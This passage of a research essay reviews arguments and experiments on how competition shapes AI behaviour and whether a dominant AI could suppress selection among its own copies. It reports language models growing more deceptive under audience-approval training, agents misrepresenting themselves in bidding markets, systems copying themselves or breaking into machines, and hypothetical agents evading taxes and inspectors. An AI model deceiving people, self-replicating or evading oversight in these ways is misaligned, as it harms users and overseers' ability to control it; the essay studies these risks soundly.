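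A rule like this would directly affect how a short lead might grow. It would also restrain every company at once, whereas no fish farmer in Alexander's example could restrain all the others alone. Critics doubt that the companies should design it. Karpf objects that the leading firm should not set the pace for everyone, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have begun.

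Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. On that view, a nine-month lead allows at most nine months of delay.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, reply that the present gap is the wrong measure. What matters is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. Part of China's ability comes from its own chips, talent and data, and part comes from America through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training material and spying. The second part would slow down along with its source.

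ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by working through cases. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for anything to copy, so the real gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead, but by less than one might expect. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months of lead, each doubling is worth a little over three months, so American companies could give up half their computing power and lose about three months. ChinaTalk therefore thinks the United States could regulate without first securing China's agreement.

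This seems right for a modest slowdown but less so for a long one, because China's own research could eventually close the gap, as the follower's research does in Gan's model of a pause.

Qian's criticism is more about politics than measurement. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead America would need before it could safely slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have trailed on general benchmarks throughout the past year, yet many people still believe China is about to win. They point to its engineers, electricity or data, but Qian thinks none of these would let it overtake America during a slowdown. If no lead is ever considered large enough, the need to get ahead first can always be used to argue against regulation.

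In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to make them irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume the United States still controlled it.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, accepts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the size of America's lead limits what it can do alone, but draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei's. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead is nowhere near that long. The project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the project would want America to resume development as slowly as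 it could without losing.

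## Evidence that competition changes how AI systems behave

If the leading AI developers stay within a few months of one another in capability, their systems will keep competing for customers, money and computing power. Whether this competition threatens anything people value depends on how it changes the systems' behavior. Arguments about this used to be almost entirely theoretical, but since 2024 researchers have run experiments in which language models compete for buyers, votes or their own survival.

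### The case for expecting selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. He reasoned that selection may come to dominate AI development, because companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will adopt whichever systems work best and leave more and more decisions to them. He also argued that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to build kind ones.

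Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not anyone intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then readier to mate. A lion that spared them would leave fewer descendants, so the behaviour can spread without any lion understanding why. Similarly, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's agent can do everything the first one can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected, so it should earn more on average, and other companies will copy it.

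Evolution also produces altruism, mostly towards relatives and towards partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect humans from far more capable machines, because humans would not be their relatives and might have little to offer in return.

The example of the two companies assumes that breaking the law is profitable. If a fraud earns $10 and the fine is $2,000, the dishonest agent loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 0.5%. Selection would then favour the honest agent. So the second premise depends a good deal on what buyers, courts and regulators can detect.

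### AI as a domestic animal

In their 2025 philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that selection produces selfish creatures mainly when nobody directs it. Dogs meet all the conditions for selection, but people decide which ones reproduce. They have bred many kinds to be meek and obedient, and they often kill dogs that attack humans or prevent them from breeding. People have also decided which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-5 did not come from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

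A domestic animal is not necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight. The result depends on what the breeders want, which in a market depends partly on what customers want. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

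They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has far more uses and far more ways to go wrong, and engineers understand its inner workings less well. But they argue that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Some breeding experiments went badly, and some potato varieties turned out poisonous, but the breeders' ignorance of genetics didn't make the plants selfish.

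Heylighen (2026) gives a different reason for optimism in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that language models have no desire of their own to survive or dominate. Living things must constantly find food, repair themselves and avoid danger, and natural selection has removed those that lacked the drive to do so. A language model does none of this. It produces text for other people and takes its goals from their prompts. Heylighen may well be right about the models, but the argument doesn't quite answer Hendrycks, whose definition of selfishness doesn't require desires. Under that definition, an agent that lies to customers because its owner copied the most profitable instructions would still be selfish.

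Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They expect dangerous traits to evolve if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, whether digital or biological.

The disagreement is partly about how near that case is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They accept that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also think controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders have to judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss rare failures.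 If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand catastrophes.

Researchers from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary took part in this work. An article from the centre adds that developers will probably select for greater cognitive capacity, which may weaken their control over AI. Dog breeding never carried the risk of producing an animal more intelligent than its breeder. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators should measure how close a system is to evolving by itself, instead of relying on a general distinction between bred and wild AI.

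### Models trained to win over an audience

Domestication would work only if buyers rewarded good behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from what an audience likes. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories, all based on real product descriptions, biographies and news articles.

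For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different biographies, who commented on the versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments. Afterwards they compared each trained model with the same model before training on new items, and had GPT-4o check the messages for problems, such as claims the source didn't support.

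These results are for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points, and the last two columns give the share of messages with the problem.

| Task and problem | Model | Gain | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
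| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract gives some more striking results, but several combine a gain from one model or method with a harm from another. For example, it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, which comes from the simpler training method, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which comes from text feedback.

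The rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models, both methods and five kinds of problem. Both exceptions were for Llama's disinformation on social media. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models had been instructed to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was 189%, for disinformation in Qwen's posts, but more than 95% of those posts still contained no detected disinformation.

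The results were less consistent when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%, although the trained models still won more often than the untrained ones.

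To see whether real people would respond the same way, El and Zou showed them pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained version of Llama and one by the untrained version. People preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that people reward deception. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained detected misrepresentation. Even if misrepresentation had raised each of those pitches' chance of winning from 50% to 100%, it would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, which an honest seller could perhaps have used too.

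The simulated customers also had no way to discover that the case wasn't silicone, return it or warn other buyers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish such made-up claims. Because El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, we can't tell how much of the change came from competition and how much would follow from any training on an audience's approval.

AI suppliers can restrain their customers to some extent. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, the service rejected the election material. They found no similar barrier to training a model for sales or social media.

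### Agents that can go bankrupt

El and Zou's experiment used training as a stand-in for selection, while *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used selection itself. Its 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had slightly different standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

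One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) an agent produced. When an agent ran out of money, it was replaced by a new one that used a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or whether their answers were right, so they couldn't deliberately game the rules.

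Agents initially lost units at about the same rate in both markets. They began with an accuracy of 37%, so in the first market they lost an average of 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 units a round. In the second, they used about 309 tokens per answer and lost an average of 209 units a round. At either rate, a typical agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

By the last round, accuracy had risen to 94% in the first market and fallen to 10% in the second. The surviving instructions in the first market told agents to work step by step and check their calculations. One surviving instruction in the second market began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of the second market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

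Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version with random replacement, in which accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance. But if it was real, rewording the instructions tends to make agents more careful, and selection in the second market was strong enough to overcome that tendency.

This is the clearest experimental case of value erosion so far. Nobody wanted wrong answers, but accuracy took more tokens and earned nothing, so it mostly disappeared. The same process made agents far more accurate when the market rewarded accuracy. We can use the final averages to estimate how large a fine for mistakes would favor careful agents in a market that also charges for tokens. Careful agents used 443 tokens per question and were wrong 6% of the time, while careless ones used 160 and were wrong 90% of the time. At one unit per token, the extra care costs 283 units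 per question and prevents 0.84 mistakes, so it pays if the fine for a mistake is more than about 340 units. Below that, the careless agents should take over.

Most buyers would care whether an answer is right, but many can't check it, which affects the seller in much the same way as if they didn't care. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of problem, and its agents never trade or talk to each other.

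*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment with bankruptcies, this one with rewards tied to solving the task. Agents bid for the right to take the next step in a problem. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its own step earns. An agent that pays 5 and leaves the problem in a state for which the next agent pays 8 makes a profit of 3. Useful agents therefore get rich, even if they never take the final step. The system produces variations on the rich agents and replaces the bankrupt ones.

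On a set of mathematics problems, competition improved a population of deliberately limited agents from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%, and to 57.0% in the best run. The same model working alone without those limits scores 51.9%, which is higher than the population's average but lower than its best run. In a data-transfer task, the agents found plans with an average cost of 673, compared with 930 for another evolutionary method. These scores measure success at the task, not whether the agents became more or less honest.

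### Cooperation and price wars

Selection can also favour generosity. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which a player can give away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice the amount. No two agents met twice, so agents could benefit from giving only through reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its previous turn and how the recipient's partner in that turn had behaved. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

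In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average over ten generations, while those on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little and those on GPT-4o became less generous. The Claude agents succeeded in cooperating in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of between 50% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude's did better, but Gemini's punished each other so often that they all became poorer.

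Every model faced the same selection rules, so the opposite results must have come from the models and from chance. Selection may not have caused all of the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, which suggests that the model tended towards generosity even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes did not test this by running a version in which survivors were chosen at random. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues in which restaurants run by AI competed for AI customers and the quality of their products improved.

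A more recent experiment, *Agent Bazaar* (2026), varied the competitive pressure on the agents. Five AI-run firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days, and each customer bought from the cheapest of the one, three or five firms they could see. When Gemini 3 Flash set the prices, firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. On average, 87% went bankrupt, and the surviving monopolist then charged 3.42 times its cost. Not all other models behaved this way in the same market, and training for stable pricing helped.

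*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closest to separating the effects of competition from those of other hardships. AI sellers faced higher platform fees, heavy debts or a price war. In a market with reputation scores, adding warrants to back sellers' claims almost ended deception under higher fees and heavy debts. In a price war, deception returned to about the level in markets with reputation scores alone. The safeguard failed there, but sellers did not come to rely on fraud, since dishonest sales supplied only about 3–4% of profits.

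Agents that behave safely can still win under competition. *MemeEconomy* (2026) compares how models act alone in normal conditions, alone in a desperate financial situation, and in a tournament. Mistral Large's score for acknowledging the risks it was taking fell from 55% in normal conditions to 31% in desperation and 18% in the tournament. But the winners, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4, behaved safely.

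In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts, and most misrepresented themselves from the start. Permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more dishonest without helping it win. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents won more contracts through deception once they could reflect on their results and rewrite their own instructions. If so, lying helped agents win only when it was skilful, which is worrying because newer models are more skilful.

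All of these runs were short. Pilgrim's agents adapted within 25 rounds because the wrong instructions bankrupted them in about five. Slower erosion could go undetected in tests of this length. In 25 rounds, the software variant that copied itself 5% faster would grow only from 1% of its population to about 3%, a change that few experiments would detect. But the simulations may also make erosion look harder to stop than it is, because they mostly leave out how people would respond. Real companies can see what is happening and change their instructions, and customers can go elsewhere or demand new laws.

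### Selection among the owners of AI

Competition could also harm people without making any AI system less obedient. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that selection can act on the firms and states that use AI. These institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people.

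Suppose taxes on wages fall from half of a government's revenue to 5% as machines replace workers. A general strike would then threaten much less of the government's income. Voters may still be able to remove the government, but it has lost one strong reason to keep them content. Firms that replace their staff can undercut those that don't, and spend some of the profits on lobbying for rules that favour automation. Although each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, owners who ask for slower decisions and more human involvement lose business to those who don't.

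Competition can select among AI companies as well as among their systems, which is a problem for the comparison with domestic animals. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to have the traits its developers want, as domestic animals have the traits their breeders want. But a company that insists on gentle, closely supervised AI might build it and still go bankrupt.

The main objection is that people with obedient and very capable AI could get excellent advice on where the trend was leading, and help drafting laws or negotiating treaties to stop it. People could also lose their jobs without losing control, since they could still own shares in the automated firms, and governments could tax those firms and distribute the money. According to Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, people whose AI obeys them can also use it to protect their influence as effectively as anyone else can.

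That seems a good reply to the idea that humanity would lose control without noticing. It is a weaker reply to the problem of incentives, because good advice doesn't enforce an agreement. Alexander's fish farmers understood their situation, and their pact still failed. People would have a much better chance if they acted while governments and companies still needed their work, because they could withhold it.

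## Whether competition would continue inside a single dominant power

Suppose one AI system became so dominant that no other state, company or machine could threaten or outgrow it. It would probably still have many parts. It might run as millions of copies in many data centres, with separate systems for research, energy and security. Some of these could gain computing power at the expense of others, so selection might continue among them even without outside rivals.

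### The Price equation

Biologists have a standard way of keeping these two kinds of selection apart. George Price, who had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before turning to evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in a population into two parts. One part comes from some members outgrowing others, and the other from changes in the members themselves. With average fitness on the left, as in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, it is

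w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here *z* is any measurable trait of a unit, which could be a cell, a firm or a state. Fitness, *w*, is how much the unit grows or how many successors it leaves, and a bar over a letter means an average. In words:

mean fitness × change in the average trait = selection among units + change within units.

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is negative if units with more of the trait grow more slowly. The last term is the average change inside the units, with fast-growing units counting for more.

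In the earlier example of two equally rich powers, suppose the one growing by 2% a year spends 10% of its income on art and leisure, while the one growing by 3% spends nothing on them. The average share starts at 5%. Mean fitness is 1.025 and the covariance is −0.00025, so in the first year the average falls by about 0.024 percentage points, because the slower-growing power now makes up a slightly smaller part of the world. If that power also cuts its spending from 10% to 9% out of fear, the second term is −0.0051, which lowers the average by another half a percentage point, about twenty times the effect of its slower growth that year.

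If only one power remains, it has nothing to differ from, so the covariance is zero, and in this sense a singleton ends selection among powers. But the second term remains, and it shows only that the unit changed, not why. *The Price Equation Program* gives the usual interpretation for groups, in which the first term is selection between groups and the second is selection between individuals within them. The gentler power might have cut its arts budget because its rulers changed their minds, or because the ministries that spent nothing on art grew at the expense of the rest. To find out which, one can apply the equation again to the ministries, and then to the offices inside each ministry.

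The equation can't predict which of these will happen, because it is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). The split also doesn't by itself show at which level selection acts (Martins and Nomura 2026, *Beyond formal equivalence*). For example, one department might outgrow another only because it happens to contain more fast-copying agents. The difference would appear in the equation as selection among departments, although the cause was the success of individual agents.

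Gardner also writes the selection term as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best relates fitness to the trait. The variance and the slope correspond to two of the three conditions for selection, variation and differing success. A dominant AI could stop selection among its copies by removing either of these conditions or the third, inheritance.

### A tax on fast copying

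Bostrom's proposal to tax some agents and subsidise others would work on the slope. Consider again a software variant that leaves 105 copies for every 100 that an ordinary agent leaves. A tax that removes a fraction *t* of its copies cancels the advantage when

1.05 × (1 − *t*) = 1, so *t* = 1 − 1/1.05 ≈ 4.8%.

But suppose one agent in a thousand is a fast variant that has found a way to evade the tax, and its copies inherit the trick. The ratio of evaders to everyone else starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. They make up half the population when 1.05ⁿ = 999, which gives

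*n* = ln 999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 142 rounds.

If the agents copied themselves daily, the evaders would take over in less than five months, and halfway through that period they would still be only about 3% of the population. The result might be worse than having no tax, because the agents that took over would be good at deceiving the authority as well as at copying themselves.

The authority could eliminate the evaders without catching every one. If inspectors find and delete a fraction *d* of them each round, the evaders multiply by 1.05 × (1 − *d*), so they die out once *d* is above the same 4.8%. Inspectors who catch only 3% delay the takeover to about 377 rounds. Inspectors would have to catch more than half in every round if a variant copied itself twice as fast as the others. The evaders that are hardest to detect would survive longest, so the inspectors would have to keep getting better.

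A dominant AI could also create selection among its subordinates by the way it manages them. If it gives more computing power to the research teams that report the best results, it rewards good reports whether or not they are true. In the simulated market with no fine for mistakes, careless agents took over because accuracy used more tokens and earned nothing. A central authority that can't check its subordinates' work would create similar conditions.

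### Rivalry among the cells of a body

An animal's body controls its own cells far more tightly than any government controls its citizens. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes five forms of cooperation that a body needs from its cells. They must limit their multiplication, die when the body no longer needs them, do specialised work, share food and oxygen, and maintain their surroundings. Cancer cells cheat by multiplying without limit, surviving when they should die, drawing new blood vessels towards themselves and destroying the tissue around them.

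Large, complex organisms have evolved independently at least seven times, including as animals, land plants and fungi. Aktipis and colleagues found disorganised masses of cells that no longer do their proper work in every form of multicellular life they surveyed. Organisms can still control their cells very well. In more than 9,000 post-mortem examinations, pathologists found cancer in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds. Whales and elephants get less cancer than their number of cells would suggest, so control need not weaken as an organisation grows. More than 380 examinations of laboratory naked mole rats revealed no malignant tumours, though vets have since found a few in zoo animals.

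Selection also happens in bodies that seem healthy. *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019) explains that mutant families of cells gradually colonise people's skin and oesophagus as they age. *Commonalities and differences in the mutational signature and somatic driver mutation landscape* reports that Martincorena's team found mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* in 12–80% of the cells of normal ageing oesophagus. These mutants have outcompeted neighbouring cells without killing the people who carry them. In mice, such mutants may even be useful. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that they spread through healthy tissue but impair the growth of tumours. So a dominant AI might contain much internal selection and still pursue its original goals.

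However, bodies owe their controls to competition with other bodies. Animals whose cells escaped control early in life left fewer young, so over hundreds of millions of years selection between bodies, the first term of Price's equation, improved the defences against selection inside them. A singleton would have no such history, and if its controls were poor, no better-designed singleton would exist to replace it. Animals also need to control their cells for only one lifetime. Each animal starts from a single cell, and nearly all the mutant cells it accumulates die with it. A dominant AI that meant to last forever would need either much better controls or some way to start afresh.

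In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) points out that cells mostly carry out the commands in their shared DNA, while markets, elections and contests for status inside a state drive its policies. Copies of one AI would share their code, so they would probably behave more like cells at first, but they might become more like citizens as they learned different things in different jobs.

### Tokugawa Japan

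The Tokugawa shogunate came unusually close, for a human government, to being a singleton within Japan. It took power in 1603, after more than a century of civil war. Portuguese traders had brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon adopted them in large numbers. The shogunate licensed gun-making and ordered fewer guns over time. In the 1630s it banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and confined most foreign trade to a few ports. After a rebellion in 1637–38, the country had no major war for over two centuries.

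In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin made this a famous example of a society abandoning a weapon. Historians have since objected that guns never disappeared and that farmers kept a great many to drive deer and boar off their crops. It would be more accurate to say that the shogunate stopped an arms race.

The Tokugawa shogunate let more than 200 competing lords keep their own domains and soldiers. But they had to spend every other year in the capital, Edo, and leave their families there as hostages when they went home. The journeys and the second household used up much of their income, which worked rather like Bostrom's tax on the agents most likely to cause trouble.

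This lasted until 1853, when the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate had nothing to match them and gave in. Two domains whose lords had been on the losing side in 1600, Satsuma and Chōshū, then bought modern Western rifles and led the alliance that overthrew the shogunate in 1868. The shogunate had suppressed the rivalry among the lords for two and a half centuries without ending it.

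Japan is only one case, and historians disagree about how long the shogunate would have lasted if the ships had never come. It was already short of money and faced frequent peasant protests. Still, a government with no computers and very slow communications suppressed internal military competition for about ten generations. A dominant AI could watch its subordinates much more closely and might face no outside threat for a long time.

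### Decay without competitors

A dominant power might deteriorate even if no part of it ever rebelled. In a reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust solution to the "rot and suicide" of large systems. A badly run world government would have no rivals to replace it.

Hanson adds that competition has governed life on Earth for about four billion years, and that most of the lives it produced seem to have been worth living, at least among creatures with brains. For bad situations like those in Alexander's essay, he recommends innovation, with people testing possible solutions on a small scale so that others can copy the ones that work.

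Organisations tend to decay, but the evidence can't show what would happen without competitors. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world and no organism has ever included all of life (except perhaps at the very beginning). Every system in Hanson's record had rivals, but many decayed anyway, and competition mostly replaced them rather than curing them. Many of the usual causes of decay in human institutions, such as founders dying and successors caring about other things, might also not apply to a machine.

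A dominant AI could run Hanson's small trials itself, for example by letting a hundred teams try different ways of making steel and then adopting the best. But allowing some variation and copying whatever succeeded would bring back a little of the competitive selection it had stopped. The AI would need to make sure that the trials selected better ways of making steel without also selecting teams that cared more about winning than about steel.

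### Whether a mind can be fully unified

The Palladium magazine essay *God Hates Singletons* predicts that any would-be singleton would fall apart. According to the essay, no mind or state has ever been fully unified, and those we know hold together mainly while they face outside resistance. Army branches, industries and cities have conflicting interests even when they agree on ultimate aims. An AI would have the same problem whenever it created separate parts for separate functions, or built two incompatible technologies to see which worked better. With no enemy left outside, each part would try to become independent of the rest and would lose any values that didn't help it compete.

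The essay also argues that a successful value system undermines itself by changing the world it was designed for. Americans' idea of liberty, for example, was much clearer in the eighteenth century than it is now. Lastly, the essay cites mathematical limits on what a formal system can prove about itself, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Yudkowsky's research institute spent many years trying to design an AI that would provably keep its values, and didn't succeed.

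The mathematics supports less than the essay claims. An AI doesn't need to prove its own consistency to check that two files are identical, so the theorems don't prevent exact copying. They matter more when an AI has to approve a successor more intelligent than itself, whose behaviour it can't fully predict. The generalisation about minds and states also leaves out bodies, since a well-fed animal with no predators nearby doesn't usually lose control of its organs. Bostrom's definition of a singleton also allows any amount of internal disagreement, as long as no part can overthrow the whole.

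Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also doubt that a single mind will come to dominate, because they see intelligence as plural and social. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways of combining people and didn't require better individual brains. They cite their finding that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate among several points of view when working through hard problems. This behavior emerged from training that rewarded only correct answers, and accuracy improved when the researchers deliberately strengthened the debate. Agents can now also split into copies, give each copy a different part of a task and recombine the results. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow like a city and want AI systems to check one another, as the branches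 of a government do.

Petter Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans's work, objects in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups can make their members stupider as well as cleverer, and that nobody knows which effect would be stronger among AI agents. Holme also thinks that people should stop basing such arguments on analogies with human society, because AI may soon stop resembling it.

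Even if intelligence is plural, selection won't necessarily continue. The voices in a model's reasoning don't own resources or leave copies of themselves, and they disappear when the model has its answer. Agents that split up and recombine are closer to a population, but if each copy returns its results and then shuts down, the copies still inherit nothing from one another. Selection becomes possible when copies last, keep what they have learned and receive more computing power for doing well. People will probably want all these features in useful agents, and so might a dominant AI.

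### Hayek's knowledge problem

The less a dominant AI could know, the more independence it would have to give its subordinates. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A haulier knows which lorries are coming back half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what the regular customers like. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words or goes out of date before it could reach the planner. If the same were true for machines, a dominant AI would have to leave many decisions to local agents, and those agents could gradually diverge.

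Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that a company can store and move, and it lets one decision-maker process far more information. In their model, a headquarters works with *N* local managers, and each manager runs one branch. The number λ shows how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the branches, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could produce alone. If headquarters can keep track of only *K* branches at once, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

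λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can follow 25 branches needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 4.8, compared with about 1.2 if it can follow all 100. The formula applies only if local knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, decentralised ownership is better in the model, as Hayek thought.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies in which groups of AI agents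 often did no better than one strong agent, which counts against the plural view of intelligence.

They acknowledge that unusual situations leave little data to learn from, and that more machines create more contingencies that nobody foresaw. The economy might become a thousand times harder to plan as the planner becomes a thousand times more capable. Their model also covers efficiency but doesn't address loyalty. Still, it removes one reason to expect a dominant AI to lose control, since an authority that can follow every branch is also better able to notice an evader before its copies spread.

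### Lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on Forethought's website, makes the fullest case that a dominant power could keep its values. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do almost any work humans can. The essay argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values without error, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

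Assadi, who draws on this work, explains how an AI could preserve its values in ways that human institutions can't. The founders of a state can leave only written instructions, which lose some of their meaning, and their successors may disagree with those instructions. An AI doesn't have to die or retire. It could store its values as data, correct any errors in that data and protect the computers that hold it. If some of its systems drifted from those values anyway, it could reset them to an earlier state.

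Digital error correction can make accidental changes to an AI's goals extremely unlikely. Suppose an AI stores 21 copies of a goal, and each has a 1% chance of corruption in any year, independently of the others. At the end of each year, the AI compares the copies and restores the majority version. It loses the original only if at least 11 copies are corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Over a billion years, the risk is about one in thirty million.

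Resetting agents keeps inherited changes from accumulating. If the dominant AI restored every agent from a clean copy after every 50 rounds, the tax evaders would grow from 0.1% to only about 1.1% of the population before they disappeared. The AI would also lose anything useful its agents had learned since the last reset, unless it could separate this from the changes it didn't want. A company that reset its agents this way might fall behind its competitors, but a singleton has none and could safely spend half its resources on checking itself. Internal selection therefore seems much easier to stop than competition between powers.

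Some people who take lock-in seriously are not confident about it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-run future, and describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

The copies may not fail independently, because a flaw in their common design, or an argument that persuades one of them, could affect all 21 at once. An AI could also preserve the text of a goal perfectly and still apply it differently as the world changed, as Americans have done with liberty. It could start up an early copy of itself to ask for a ruling, but that copy would have to rely on its successor's description of the case. The checking system itself could go wrong. Aktipis and colleagues note that cancers often exploit the immune response, which normally removes invaders, so that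 the resulting inflammation helps them grow.

These difficulties make a stable period of thousands of years much more plausible than one of trillions, but none of them shows that lock-in is impossible.

### Distance and other civilisations

Distance also delays central control. Radio signals take about 4 to 21 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a question and its answer take twice as long. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give these figures for the round trip, but they match the one-way time.) Machines on Mars therefore have to make many decisions for themselves.

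Messages between stars take longer to arrive than a takeover might need. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away. If agents in a colony there copied themselves daily, tax evaders could grow from one in a thousand to half the population in 142 days, and the news would take more than four years to reach Earth. An order to stop them would arrive more than eight years after the takeover. The colony would therefore need its own inspectors, backups and stored values from the start. If there were a thousand colonies and each had a 0.1% chance per century of breaking away, about one would do so each century. A colony that broke away and then expanded faster than the loyal ones would bring back selection among powers.

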